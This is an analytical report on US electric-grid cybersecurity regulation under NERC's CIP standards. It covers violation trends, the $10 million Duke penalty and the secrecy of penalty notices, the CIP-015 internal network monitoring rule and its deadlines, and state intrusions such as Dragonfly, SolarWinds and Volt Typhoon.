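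Staff have to use judgment in cases that fall between one forgotten server and a failed program. ReliabilityFirst expects even strong programs to miss some patches, because patching is frequent and covers many devices. It considers the risk higher when a utility does not limit the number and duration of lapses.

### What a rising count can mean

Behr (2017), in *Cyber audits show compliance is up, but so is complacency*, reported on a ReliabilityFirst staff briefing about the region's CIP violations in 2016. Self-reports had risen from 108 to 153, and violations found by auditors from 12 to 32. The time a violation lasted before anyone reported or discovered it had fallen from 221 days to 104.

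Jason Blake, then ReliabilityFirst's general counsel, thought companies were getting stronger. The shorter detection time and a drop in "severe" violations from 19 in 2012 to none in 2016 support his view. If he was right, utilities had improved their security and were noticing smaller problems sooner.

The higher counts could also mean that utilities were making more mistakes. ReliabilityFirst's staff acknowledged that a large number of reports can reflect either strong detection or weak prevention. Auditors' share of the findings rose from 10% to 17%, which one would not expect if utilities had simply become better at catching problems first.

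Stricter rules are a third possible explanation. Blake pointed out that the auditors were checking a complex new set of requirements, version 5 of the standards, which took effect on July 1, 2016. The change may also have lowered the average detection time, even if utilities were no quicker to find problems, because by the end of the year nobody could have been breaking a new rule for more than six months.

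A few companies can also distort the totals. In 2014, two utilities accounted for 92 of the 117 violations that auditors found in the region. If regional staff had audited those two in a different year, the trend would have looked very different.

Newer figures are just as hard to interpret. ReliabilityFirst received 412 reports of violations of all kinds in 2021, 532 in 2022, 391 in 2023, 372 in 2024 and 475 in 2025. The region's security is unlikely to have worsened by more than a quarter in 2022, recovered the next year and then worsened again in 2025. In the West, CIP self-reports have risen 50% in four years, with a notable increase in patching violations, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). WECC attributes changes in self-reporting to the strength of utilities' controls, new versions of standards, and problems that affect several related companies at once.

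Stricter rules clearly matter for security plans covering low-impact systems. Another edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* noted that self-reports about these plans had kept rising since the requirements first applied in 2020. Before then, utilities could have had the same weaknesses without violating anything.

Tom Alrich told Behr that utilities might report few violations because they don't understand the requirements well enough to notice when they break them. He saw no correlation between a utility's number of violations and the quality of its security.

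Detection time is a better measure than the number of reports, provided the rules stay the same. WECC uses it to judge how well utilities find their own problems, but it doesn't cover problems that nobody has found. The failure rate in auditors' random samples would be more useful for those, because it doesn't depend on a utility's willingness to report.

### Does leniency free attention or hide weakness?

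One argument for leniency is that utilities have many chances to make a mistake. If a utility tracks patches separately for 1,000 devices and checks each one every 35 days, it makes more than 10,000 checks a year. Even if staff get 99.9% of them right, they will get about ten wrong. Negotiating a settlement over each mistake would occupy engineers and lawyers at the utility, the Regional Entity and NERC, with little benefit to the grid.

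Faster handling of minor cases seems to have reduced the backlog. NERC's backlog of violations fell by nearly 50% in 2025, RTO Insider reported. ReliabilityFirst closed 37 cases within 180 days in the three years from 2022 to 2024, and 228 such cases from the start of 2025 to July 2026. These figures show that regulators process cases more quickly, but not whether staff spend the time they save on the more dangerous ones.

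The simplified routes also save the utility less work than they might seem to, because they remove the fine but not the duty to report. After a forgotten patch, for example, the utility still has to document the lapse, explain its cause and prove that it won't happen again.

The main argument against leniency is that regional staff depend on the utility to describe its own violation. They can ask questions and demand evidence, but they start from the utility's account of what the device does and who can reach it. The utility has an interest in understating the risk. It may also be mistaken, as FERC's auditors found when companies misjudged how much generation their control rooms could affect. If the utility wrongly thinks a server is isolated and its network diagram contains the same mistake, the case file will look consistent.

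Small faults can also add up to a larger risk. In the 2019 case, some devices did not limit failed logins, while 17 workstations and five systems that controlled physical entry did not record them. Regional staff rated both problems moderate. The faults were on different machines, but if one machine had had both, an intruder could have kept guessing passwords without leaving a record. The full notice listed all ten violations together and traced them to shared causes, including weak management oversight. If a utility had reported the same faults separately over two years, and staff had closed each one as a compliance exception, the pattern would have been much easier to miss. Regulators sometimes consider the combined risk, as they did in a 2019 case that journalists linked to Duke Energy.

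As a partial remedy, NERC now has regional staff assign each case a code for its underlying cause, and they had coded 1,800 cases by mid-2025. More than 40% of the causes were controls that failed to prevent mistakes or procedures that were missing or inadequate. If one utility's minor cases keep receiving the same code, staff have a reason to look for a larger problem.

NERC also tracks repeat offenses. Over five years, regulators increased the penalty or chose a stricter enforcement process because of past violations in fewer than 16% of moderate and serious cases. This is mildly reassuring, but the figure excludes minimal-risk violations, which are the most likely to accumulate unnoticed.

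### What reviews of closed cases have found

Each year, FERC and NERC staff jointly review a sample of compliance exceptions and FFTs to see whether the Regional Entities handled them properly. The latest review found no issues, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025), and NERC concluded that both programs were meeting FERC's expectations.

This is good evidence that regional staff don't routinely let serious cases through, at least when the file shows how serious they are. But the reviewers work from evidence that the Regional Entities supply, much of which came from the utility, so they could catch a rating that doesn't match the file more easily than a file that leaves out an important fact. A sample of closed cases also can't include a violation that a utility never reported.

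Regulators could test candor directly by inspecting equipment at randomly chosen utilities and counting the violations the utilities had known about but not disclosed. FERC's own audits come closest to this, but without published counts they can't show how much utilities leave out.

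## Fines and the secrecy about who was fined

Regulators close most cases without a fine, so they rely on occasional large penalties to discourage serious neglect across the industry. A fine can deter a utility if it exceeds what the utility would save by neglecting a rule. It can also embarrass the utility in front of customers, investors and state officials, but only if they hear about it. In 2010, NERC stopped naming utilities that violate the CIP standards, and since 2020 it has published almost nothing about individual cases.

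### The $10 million penalty

On January 25, 2019, NERC sent FERC a Notice of Penalty for 127 CIP violations by a group of related companies it did not name. The companies had agreed to pay $10 million, the largest publicly known CIP penalty. A week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019) reported in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* that industry sources had identified the companies' owner as Duke Energy, which served more than 7 million electricity customers. The Wall Street Journal also named Duke. Duke declined to comment.

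NERC rated 13 of the violations serious and most of the others moderate. None caused a power outage. According to SecurityWeek's *U.S. Energy Firm Fined $10 Million for Security Failures*, the serious violations included badly configured firewalls, shared passwords, missing security monitoring, and patches left uninstalled for months or years. Duke reported some of the violations itself, and auditors found others.

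NERC laid much of the blame on management. The law firm Steptoe quoted NERC's finding that managers had "passively accepted" earlier violations and allowed a culture in which the problems continued for more than five years. Departments worked in isolation and communicated poorly. NERC treated managers' lack of involvement as a reason for a higher penalty.

An intruder could have exploited many of these faults, so the case went well beyond missing documents. But the faults lasted for years at a company that was already subject to audits and required to comply.

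Besides paying the fine, Duke promised in the settlement to create a central department to oversee CIP compliance, involve senior leaders more closely, hold annual compliance drills and buy better tools to track devices and access. These measures may well have cost more than the fine.

### Are the fines large enough?

The penalty works out to about $79,000 per violation. It equaled about 0.04% of Duke's 2019 revenue of about $25 billion and was far below the legal maximum.

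Whether a fine deters a company depends more on what the company saves by breaking the rule than on how easily its revenue covers the fine. In a hypothetical example, a utility saves $2 million a year for five years by understaffing its patching program, then faces a one-in-three chance of a $10 million fine. It saves $10 million and can expect to lose about $3.3 million. Even a record fine may therefore be too small if regulators often miss the neglect or settle for much less. The threat of expensive repairs or bad publicity would have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

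Most known penalties are much smaller than Duke's. Mabee (2022), in *COVERUP UPDATE*, a database of CIP cases, lists these penalties of $1 million or more:

| Date filed | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Not named | $1.7 million |
| October 2016 | Not named | $1.125 million |
| February 2018 | Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | $2.7 million |
| January 2019 | Duke Energy, according to the press | $10 million |
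| May 2019 | Not named (two cases) | $1 million each |
| August 2019 | Not named | Probably $2.1 million; the entry is missing a digit |

PG&E's penalty was the largest before Duke's. Sobczak and Behr reported that the company had left sensitive grid schematics on the open internet for ten weeks in 2016, until a friendly hacker warned it.

Mabee counted about $35.8 million in total CIP penalties from July 2010 to August 2019. Duke's fine accounts for 28% of that, and the rest averages less than $3 million a year for the whole industry.

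Duke had already paid a $5,000 fine in July 2010 for nine cases of failing to deactivate former employees' access badges on time, Mabee reported in *Duke Redux* (2019). The 2019 notice included several violations of the same kind, including a failure to cut off eight people's physical access within 24 hours.

Mabee called Duke a repeat violator, though he acknowledged that nothing showed the lapses had happened in the same place. A company with tens of thousands of employees will probably miss some deadlines in nine years. NERC's finding that managers tolerated violations is better evidence that the earlier enforcement failed, and $5,000 seems unlikely to change much at a company of Duke's size.

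The $10 million fine got the industry's attention. Steptoe told utilities that it sent a "clear message", and Sobczak and Behr's sources expected other large utilities to take note. The notice of the fine didn't name Duke, and NERC had blacked out parts of it, but it ran to 765 pages. A security manager at another utility could still read what had gone wrong, compare it with conditions at their own, and use the fine to argue for a bigger budget.

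### How the cases became secret

FERC's regulations generally make a violation public once NERC files a Notice of Penalty, and they require the notice to name the company. They make an exception for cases that involve a cybersecurity incident or whose disclosure would endanger the grid. NERC has relied on the exception since July 2010, while Mabee relies on the general rule, so much of the dispute is about whether naming a company would endanger the grid.

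NERC (2019) redacted the company's name from a notice for one of the $1 million penalties, citing a FERC statement that naming a vulnerable company could help attackers choose a target. NERC also withheld the company's size, vendors, audit dates and Regional Entity because these details could identify it.

Mabee, who had spent two decades processing public-records requests for the federal government, began requesting the names of fined companies in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. FERC refused to identify PG&E as the company fined $2.7 million, but released the name in August 2018 after he appealed. Over the next year he asked for the names in 253 more cases, involving about 1,500 companies. The electric cooperatives' association, NRECA (2019), objected together with other industry groups.

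The many requests led FERC and NERC staff to reconsider what they published. In August 2019 they issued a joint white paper, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) described as an attempt to increase transparency while protecting sensitive details. NERC would publish a cover letter with the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty, and would keep the rest of the notice secret.

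The proposal drew 77 sets of comments. In September 2020 the staff reversed it in a second white paper, which ended the publication of redacted notices. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Utility Dive that the change was "a complete 180".

| Policy | Company's name | Standard violated and penalty | Details of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | Public | Public | Public |
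| July 2010 to September 2020 | Secret, with some exceptions | Public | Partly public |
| Proposed in August 2019 | Public | Public | Secret |
| Since September 2020 | Secret | Secret | Secret |

Mabee's campaign to make the names public helped bring about a policy that hides the names and almost everything else. The staff had some reason to worry about the old arrangement, because if NERC published the details of a violation and FERC later released the utility's name, anyone could match them. The 2019 proposal would have solved that problem by hiding the details while still disclosing the name and the penalty.

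As of 2026, the public can see NERC's totals for all violations, the standards utilities violate most often, and the anonymized lessons FERC publishes from its own audits. The notices in CIP cases filed since September 2020 are not public, and neither are the amounts individual utilities paid, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later penalty exceeded Duke's.

Mabee sued FERC in November 2019. A court ordered FERC to process at least ten cases a month, and it finished in January 2022. It released 141 names and withheld 1,349. All the released names came from cases filed in 2014 or earlier, most of which involved no fine. FERC did not release Duke's name in the $10 million case. It also closed that case without naming the company, although Public Citizen and other members of the public had asked it to.

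In January 2024 FERC gave the judge ten sample notices to read in private. A year later, the court had still not ruled on either side's request for judgment. The lawsuit covers cases filed through July 2019, so even if Mabee wins, the later files would not automatically become public.

### What an attacker could learn from a name

FERC argued in its *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that a utility's name becomes dangerous when an attacker reads it alongside the public notice. It gave the example of old devices that accept only four-character passwords. A utility may have permission to keep using them, so the weakness can remain after the utility has fixed every violation in the notice. An attacker who knew the name would know which utility might still have the weakness.

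Mabee replied in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) that either the utilities had fixed the violations, so naming them would do no harm, or regulators had misled the public about the repairs. FERC's password example shows a third possibility. A utility that has neglected security for years may also have undiscovered faults. Sobczak and Behr gave this as a reason for the official secrecy about Duke, which was still overhauling its security when NERC filed the notice. They named the company because their sources said it had already improved.

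Mabee also pointed out that NERC publishes a registry that lists 1,744 companies and what each does on the grid. He thought terrorists would find that list more useful than the names of past violators. But the registry only shows which companies matter, and doesn't show which have had weak defenses, as a penalty notice can.

His argument is stronger for old cases. By 2025, all the violations in the lawsuit were more than five years old, and most were more than ten. Utilities will have replaced many of the computers involved, but probably not all of the old relays.

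FERC released the names of some utilities and withheld others. Its staff considered how old the case was, whether the utility had fixed the fault and passed an audit since, whether the violation was administrative or technical, and whether the notice revealed equipment that could not meet the rules. These criteria are sensible, but outsiders have trouble seeing how FERC applied them. Mabee cited two notices from July 6, 2010, both for violations of the same standard on training, background checks and access. NERC said in both that the utility had fixed the problem. FERC released Duke's name in one case but refused to identify the utility in the other, which had paid $7,000. The confidential file may contain a good reason for the difference, but information about missing paperwork from 2010 doesn't look especially useful to an attacker.

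State hackers also have other ways to find weak utilities, such as scanning their internet connections or breaking into their suppliers. A fined utility's name, without technical details, might save them a little time. It could be more useful to a less capable attacker who needs help choosing a target.

### What secrecy costs

Customers may pay the fine. Mabee told the court that in at least several cases, utilities had asked to recover CIP penalties through their rates without customers knowing. If a state regulator unknowingly approves such a request, shareholders lose nothing and the fine hardly deters the company. A regulator who knew about the penalty could refuse to let the utility pass it on, and could ask its executives why they had allowed the violations.

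Investors also cannot respond to a penalty they never hear about. Duke warned of cyberattacks and tighter regulation in its financial filings, but such warnings apply to almost any large utility. Investors cannot learn from them that managers have tolerated security violations for years.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether regulators impose similar fines for similar faults, or whether one company keeps making the same mistake. The public learned about Duke's repeated access violations only because journalists had sources for one case and FERC released the name in the other.

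Some of the secrecy had little to do with protecting computers. Mabee found four notices in which NERC had combined CIP violations with failures to control vegetation near power lines. The utility's name was secret for both, although NERC normally published names in vegetation cases. Knowing that a utility didn't trim its trees doesn't help a hacker, but people who live near its lines have good reason to want to know.

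It is harder to show that publishing names would improve security. In a press release about the lawsuit on his website, Mabee said that if secrecy made the grid safer, "it would have worked by now" (Grid Security Now!, 2019). But attacks continued for many reasons, and nobody knows how many more there might have been if the names had been public. FERC told the court that Mabee, in his appeal to the agency, had offered no evidence that disclosure would encourage compliance. Mabee called FERC's own warnings speculative. Researchers could run a small test by comparing the later security of PG&E and Duke with that of companies that paid large fines anonymously, but they would need the confidential files.

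Naming every violator could discourage self-reports. If a missed patch put a utility in the news, some compliance managers would look less carefully for other missed patches. Joe Weiss thinks fear of violations drives utilities to keep equipment outside the scope of the rules, yet he filed a statement supporting Mabee in the lawsuit. The two positions are compatible if regulators name only the companies with serious or repeated violations.

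### Middle courses

One compromise is to publish the name after a delay. In its May 2019 notice, NERC asked FERC to keep the company's name confidential for three years and the technical details for five. It expected the company to be less vulnerable by then, because regional staff would have dealt with any new violations and checked that the improvements had lasted.

On that schedule, NERC could have named the company in May 2022. But under FERC's rules, even after a document's protection expires, it stays secret until an official decides to release it. A policy of delayed naming would need to make release automatic unless the utility or NERC showed that a specific danger remained. Some of the executives responsible would have left by then, so the embarrassment would be weaker, but investors and state regulators could still ask what had changed.

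The 2019 white paper proposed a faster alternative, which was to publish the utility's name, the standard it violated and the penalty immediately, and keep everything else secret. An attacker would learn that a utility had violated the patching standard, but not which devices were involved. But a $10 million fine would itself reveal that the company had serious problems, perhaps before it had fixed them. Outsiders would also know too little about the violations to judge whether the fine was fair.

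For large penalties, it seems better to wait about three years before naming the utility. That gives the utility time to make repairs and still lets the public hold it to account. Cases that end without a penalty could stay anonymous, which would protect most self-reports.

State regulators should not have to wait three years to learn which utility was fined, because they may be deciding in the meantime whether its customers will pay the fine. The 2015 law behind FERC's secrecy rules also provides for voluntary sharing of protected information, so FERC could look for a way to give state regulators the name in confidence.

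NERC could also publish a yearly list of penalties with a permanent code number in place of each company's name. Researchers could then spot repeat violators and compare fines for similar violations. The list would have to leave out a company's size and region, since each part of the country has only a few very large utilities and those details could identify them.

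## From guarding the network edge to watching inside it

For most of their history, the CIP standards have focused on keeping intruders out of a utility's network and have required little that would help detect those already inside. FERC set out to change that in January 2023, and utilities have until October 2031 to comply fully.

### The perimeter and the trust inside it

CIP-005 requires a utility to set up an electronic security perimeter around the networks that connect its high- and medium-impact systems. Traffic may cross the perimeter only at access points, which are usually firewalls. The utility must record a reason for each kind of traffic it allows and block everything else. People who log in from outside must go through an intermediate system, a computer between them and the protected devices, and must prove their identity with more than a password. The utility must also know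 when vendors are connected and be able to cut them off.

These controls restrict who and what may enter the network but do much less about activity inside it. FERC pointed out in Order 887, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), that CIP-005 required utilities to look for malicious traffic only at the access points of control centers. CIP-007 requires them to detect malicious code on individual devices, but not to watch the traffic between devices. Many older industrial devices obey any correctly formed command that reaches them, so an intruder on the network may be able to operate a relay without breaking into it.

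An intruder with stolen credentials can get past the perimeter without attacking it. Suppose someone steals an engineer's password and tricks the engineer into approving the login on a phone. The intermediate system logs the intruder in as the engineer, and the firewall passes the traffic because the utility allows the engineer to connect. The intruder can then look for other devices, find an administrator's password on one of them and use it to reach the server that sends commands to substations.

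A poisoned software update takes advantage of the utility's own diligence:

1. The intruder breaks into a software company and hides malicious code in its next update.
2. The utility finds the update during its regular patch check and confirms that it came from the vendor, as CIP-010 requires. The check succeeds because the update is the vendor's own.
3. Staff install it on a server inside the perimeter.
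4. The intruder uses that server, which other devices trust, to install malicious code on them.

FERC noted that an update containing malicious code would not set off an alarm until someone detected abnormal behavior. Prompt patching, which auditors check closely, would only install the code sooner.

If a turbine manufacturer can log in to a power plant to maintain equipment there, an intruder who takes over the manufacturer's computers can use the same connection, and perhaps reach the manufacturer's other customers. A 2019 NERC assessment found that more than half of generation sites allowed outside companies electronic access.

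A test cited by FERC provides some direct evidence that weak internal monitoring helps intruders. A team from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, broke into an organization's network, took control of the system that manages logins and used it to reach other machines. Insufficient monitoring helped the team avoid detection. One test does not show how often this would work at utilities, but the method does not depend on anything specific to that organization.

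### How internal monitoring works

Internal network security monitoring has three stages: collecting traffic, detecting anything unusual in it and working out what that activity means. NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024) compares it to guards watching cameras in the hallways of a secure building because somebody may already have got past the front door.

Sensors usually receive a copy of the traffic from a network switch or a tap on the cable, so a faulty sensor is unlikely to interrupt a command to a circuit breaker. A sensor on the link between a substation and its control center can record commands that arrive from outside, but it will miss messages that one relay sends to another through a switch inside the substation.

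The utility then establishes a baseline, a description of normal traffic. Traffic in a substation may be very regular. A server might request readings from the same 60 relays every few seconds, while an engineer's workstation contacts one or two of them a month. The software should raise an alert if that workstation contacts all 60 in a minute, or if an unknown laptop appears. It also has to decode the specialized protocols that industrial devices use in order to detect a legitimate command sent from the wrong machine. FERC told NERC to take this requirement into account.

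If an intruder is already in the network when the utility records its baseline, the software may treat the intruder's traffic as normal. An alert shows only that something is unusual, so an analyst has to find out whether a crew was testing relays that day, whether the engineer really logged in, and what the workstation sent. If nobody can explain the activity, the analyst should pass it to the people who handle cyber incidents.

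NERC's *CIP-015-1* turns this into three requirements. A utility must:

- choose which traffic to collect on the basis of risk, and have methods for detecting and evaluating anomalies;
- keep the data about any activity it judges anomalous, at least until it has finished dealing with that activity;
- protect the data against unauthorized deletion or alteration, since intruders often try to erase their tracks.

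The standard covers high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems reachable from outside the perimeter over a two-way network connection. It excludes low-impact systems, medium-impact systems without such a connection, and the communication links between separate perimeters. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order approving the standard, estimates that it will affect about 400 of the 1,636 American organizations subject to the CIP standards.

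The rule on keeping data is weaker than it looks because it lets a utility discard traffic that the utility considers normal. If an intruder's activity resembles an engineer's, the utility may have no record of it when it discovers the break-in a year later. FERC had asked for records good enough to support an investigation. Storing all traffic would be expensive, but a utility could keep a summary of which devices communicated, and when, for much longer than the full contents.

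### Eleven years from compromise to last deadline

The main reason for the rule was the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, in which attackers hid code in a trusted company's software update. FERC proposed a monitoring rule in January 2022 and issued Order 887 a year later. NERC's board adopted CIP-015-1 in May 2024, and NERC submitted it to FERC in June. FERC approved it in Order 907 on June 26, 2025, but ordered NERC to extend it to access-control systems outside the perimeter.

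These are the systems that control who gets in, such as login servers, remote-access gateways and the computers that run electronic door locks. An intruder who controls a login server can enter the perimeter as a trusted user. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) reports that the drafters originally included such systems but removed them after the first round of comments, in which utilities overwhelmingly said that Order 887 did not cover them. The drafters also agreed with commenters that monitoring inside the perimeter offered the greatest benefit and that there might be cheaper ways to protect the rest.

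FERC caused some of the confusion by ordering monitoring across the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the term. It explained in Order 907 that the term included access-control systems, and issued a further clarification two months later. NERC submitted the wider standard, CIP-015-2, in June 2026, and FERC approved it on August 10.

Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) explains that NERC had tied the new deadlines to those of the first version rather than to the date of FERC's approval, so FERC could have waited until well into 2028 without changing them.

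| Deadline | What utilities must monitor by then |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter for high-impact systems, and for externally reachable medium-impact systems at control centers |
| October 1, 2029 | Access-control systems outside the perimeter that serve those control centers |
| October 1, 2030 | Networks inside the perimeter for other externally reachable medium-impact systems, such as those at substations and power plants |
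| October 1, 2031 | Access-control systems outside the perimeter that serve those other sites |

The first deadline comes almost eight years after the SolarWinds compromise was discovered, and the last almost eleven. Intruders can change their methods many times in that period.

The industry's drafting and voting account for a fairly small share of the roughly 94 months between the discovery and the first deadline. FERC took 13 months to propose a rule and another 12 to issue its order. NERC then took 17 months to write the standard and submit it, and FERC took 12 more to approve it. Utilities have about 39 months after that approval to comply, which is the longest stretch. FERC's approval can take longer than it did here. It approved the virtualization standards in March 2026, 20 months after NERC's request, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability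 Standards and Definitions* (2026).

Consensus did more damage to the rule's scope. The drafters left access-control systems out of the first version, so at both groups of sites the deadline for monitoring them falls a year after the deadline for the networks inside the perimeter. NERC also had to write the standard twice, while it had 82 other FERC directives to answer.

Some of the compliance period reflects practical limits. Microsoft told FERC that utilities would have to install equipment during planned shutdowns, which come every 12 to 18 months, and suggested at least two years. The Bonneville Power Administration and a Midwestern utility forum wanted at least three to five years for high- and medium-impact systems. But utilities can start before the deadlines. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, told FERC before Order 887 that it already monitored most of its high- and medium-impact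 systems inside the perimeter. The deadlines are therefore when the slowest utilities must start, and others may be well ahead.

### Money, analysts and unread alarms

The utilities' trade associations supported monitoring inside the perimeter but opposed extending it to access-control systems outside it. They argued that the extension would strain budgets, suppliers and staff, and that utilities might need separate tools for office-style login servers and industrial equipment. They wanted NERC to first study whether attackers were targeting access-control systems. FERC replied that the threat was already well established, citing the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon among others. Two of the three incidents in NERC's latest annual report had also been attempts to compromise access-control systems outside the perimeter.

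Neither side offered much evidence on cost. FERC said the associations had given none for their claim that the extension would be inefficient. FERC's own itemized estimates come to 340 hours and about $29,000 per utility in each of the first three years, but they cover only paperwork. They leave out the sensors, the network changes and the staff who investigate alerts, which are likely to cost far more. FERC may well be right that the benefits outweigh the costs, but it had not measured either one.

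ITC, a transmission company, objected on more technical grounds. It divides its network into many small perimeters with little traffic inside each, and thought monitoring them would achieve little for the money. FERC answered that a network's layout does not show what an intruder is doing inside it. Unusual activity should also be easiest to notice in small, predictable networks. ITC's layout would still limit how far an intruder could spread, so ITC has a reasonable case for putting its sensors at the busiest points first, which CIP-015-1 allows.

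Utilities may have more trouble finding analysts than money. NERC reported that owners of low-impact and isolated medium-impact systems agreed that a shortage of qualified staff was an obstacle, and utilities with larger systems will recruit from the same pool. Microsoft had asked FERC to make adequate staff and procedures a separate objective of the rule. FERC declined because it considered them necessary to achieve the other objectives. That is logical, but CIP-015-1 therefore does not mention staffing, and an auditor has no requirement to cite if a utility buys good sensors and assigns nobody to monitor them at night.

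Too many alerts can have the same effect as too few analysts. If a utility's sensors produce 200 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts. Staff who know nearly all alerts are harmless will start closing them without looking. The trade associations warned of this "alert fatigue", and FERC suggested that utilities set higher thresholds and better baselines.

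Raising the threshold might cut the 200 alerts to 20, which one person could check in half a shift. But the 180 dropped alerts may include the important one, because a skilled intruder tries to act like an ordinary operator, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015. Better tuning is safer than a higher threshold. A utility that tells its software about planned maintenance can remove many false alarms without ignoring the same activity at other times. Texas RE advises utilities to keep tuning their systems, which also takes skilled staff.

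### The sites left out

FERC agreed with several technology companies that low-impact systems face similar risks to larger ones. It still left them out, partly because the standards require neither an inventory of low-impact systems nor a formal perimeter around them. Without those, a utility would struggle to decide what to monitor, and an auditor could not tell whether the utility had monitored everything.

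FERC instead ordered NERC to study the problem. NERC sent questions to 1,417 organizations in May 2023 and filed its report in January 2024. Because NERC removed most of the figures from the public version, outsiders cannot check how many sites the exclusion affects or how many already have some protection. Like FERC, NERC was worried about coordinated attacks on many small sites. It called extra protections for these sites a priority and described internal monitoring as the most effective available solution.

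But NERC recommended against requiring this monitoring yet. It proposed that utilities first make inventories, divide their networks into defensible zones and strengthen remote logins, while they gained experience with monitoring at larger sites. It warned that a premature rule could lead to poor installations and give utilities a reason to keep old equipment, since modernizing it would bring them under the rule. Idaho Power had also warned that a utility might connect isolated medium-impact systems to an outside network in order to monitor them, which would give attackers a new way in.

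These are good reasons to do the work in order, but weaker reasons to set no dates, since a utility can list its equipment while it waits for a monitoring rule. For now, the next low-impact standard, CIP-003-11, will require utilities to look for malicious traffic entering and leaving their networked low-impact sites, while large sites are moving on to monitoring inside the network. In its study, NERC considered detection at the edge a useful but less effective substitute for internal monitoring, because an insider or a compromised supplier may use traffic that the utility has authorized.

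### Whether anyone acts on an alert

Even where CIP-015-1 applies, an auditor could easily check only that a sensor exists. Nearly all the examples of evidence in NERC's standard are documentation of the reasons for choosing a data feed, the software's settings, the baseline or the method for evaluating an anomaly. The scale for grading violations is based on whether a utility put its methods in place, not how well they work.

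The standard also requires less action than its purpose suggests. A utility must evaluate an anomaly "to determine further action(s)", but the standard sets no deadline for doing so. It also does not require the utility to block suspicious traffic, which is sensible because automatic blocking could stop a legitimate command. If a sensor detects an unknown device sending commands to relays at 2 a.m. on Saturday and an analyst opens the alert on Monday, the intruder has had two days to work. The utility might still comply, because it detected and evaluated the anomaly.

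The list of evidence includes records of what a utility did about the anomalies it found, and a good auditor would start there. The auditor could pick alerts at random from the sensor's own log, including those that staff dismissed, and ask when someone opened each one, what they checked and why they closed it. The rule on keeping data limits this method, because a utility must keep its proof of compliance for three years but can delete the traffic behind an alert once it has dealt with the alert. An auditor may therefore find a note that the activity was harmless and have no way to check.

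A live test would avoid that problem. With the utility's agreement, the auditor could connect a harmless, unfamiliar device to a test network that the utility monitors as usual, and time how long someone takes to respond. CIP-015-1 does not require such a test, but it would take less effort than reviewing the files, and a utility could not pass it with a sensor that nobody watches.

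## What state intrusions into American utilities show

Break-ins by government hackers test utilities differently than audits do, because intruders use whatever works, including systems outside an audit's scope. The useful questions about each known case are whether the CIP standards covered the systems, how the hackers got in, how long they stayed, who found them, and whether a CIP requirement would have stopped or exposed them. The public record rarely answers all of these questions.

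### Dragonfly

Dragonfly is a hacking unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of three Dragonfly officers. No court has tested the allegations. From 2012 to 2014, the officers allegedly broke into companies that make industrial control systems and hid malicious code in software updates. They infected more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad, including controllers used by power companies. From 2014 to 2017, they allegedly sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at more than 500 companies and other organizations. To steal engineers' logins, they also planted code on websites the engineers visited.

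The best-documented American victim is Wolf Creek, which runs a nuclear plant in Kansas. The hackers entered its business network, which had no direct connection to control equipment. A CIP audit would not have covered the computers involved, because nuclear plants have their own security rules and the CIP standards mostly don't cover business networks.

The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI described the later campaign in a March 2018 alert, tracing it to at least March 2016. The hackers first broke into small companies with weak security, then used those companies' networks to reach energy firms. Homeland Security officials later said the one control system the hackers were known to have reached belonged to a very small generator, whose loss would not have affected the wider grid.

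CIP-005 would have made the stolen logins less useful at a large control center, because it requires remote users there to have more than a password. That requirement doesn't apply to very small generators. The tainted updates would have been harder to stop, because they would have passed CIP-010's check of the software's source.

### SolarWinds

Russian hackers used the same approach on a much larger scale in 2020, when they hid code in updates to SolarWinds's network management software. About 25% of the electric utilities on the North American grid, or roughly 375, downloaded the code, according to CPO Magazine's *Utility Regulator Says SolarWinds Backdoor Was Downloaded by 1/4 of Electric Utilities*. CyberScoop reported that a minority of them ran the affected software in their OT networks. The published totals do not separate high- and medium-impact systems from the rest.

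Utility Dive reported that Manny Cancel, who then ran NERC's threat-sharing center, told reporters the "overwhelming majority" of utilities saw no sign of the hackers communicating with the planted code. NERC had asked utilities to report their own exposure, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor*, so its information depended on what they could detect.

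The good outcome is weak evidence of good defenses, because the hackers ignored most of the organizations they could have entered. About 18,000 organizations worldwide downloaded the code. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly 0.6% of those that downloaded it. If the hackers had chosen victims at random, they would have picked about two of the 375 utilities.

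CIP-005 may still have protected some utilities that installed the malicious code while following the patching rule, if they ran the software inside an electronic security perimeter. The code had to contact the hackers over the internet, and a firewall that blocks all traffic without a recorded purpose, as CIP-005 requires, could have prevented that contact. CIP-013, on supplier risk, became enforceable only in October 2020, after the tainted updates had gone out.

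### Volt Typhoon and Littleton

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that breaks into American infrastructure and then does very little. US agencies think it wants access it could use to disrupt services during a crisis or war, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of a joint advisory about the group. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

The fullest public account comes from Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two Massachusetts towns with about 15,000 people. General manager Nick Lawler told Lyons of The Register that the hackers got in through a firewall with a known flaw. The manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor managing the firewall had not installed it by August 2023. The intrusion lasted from February to November 2023, according to TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility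 networks*, which matches the 300 days reported in SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*.

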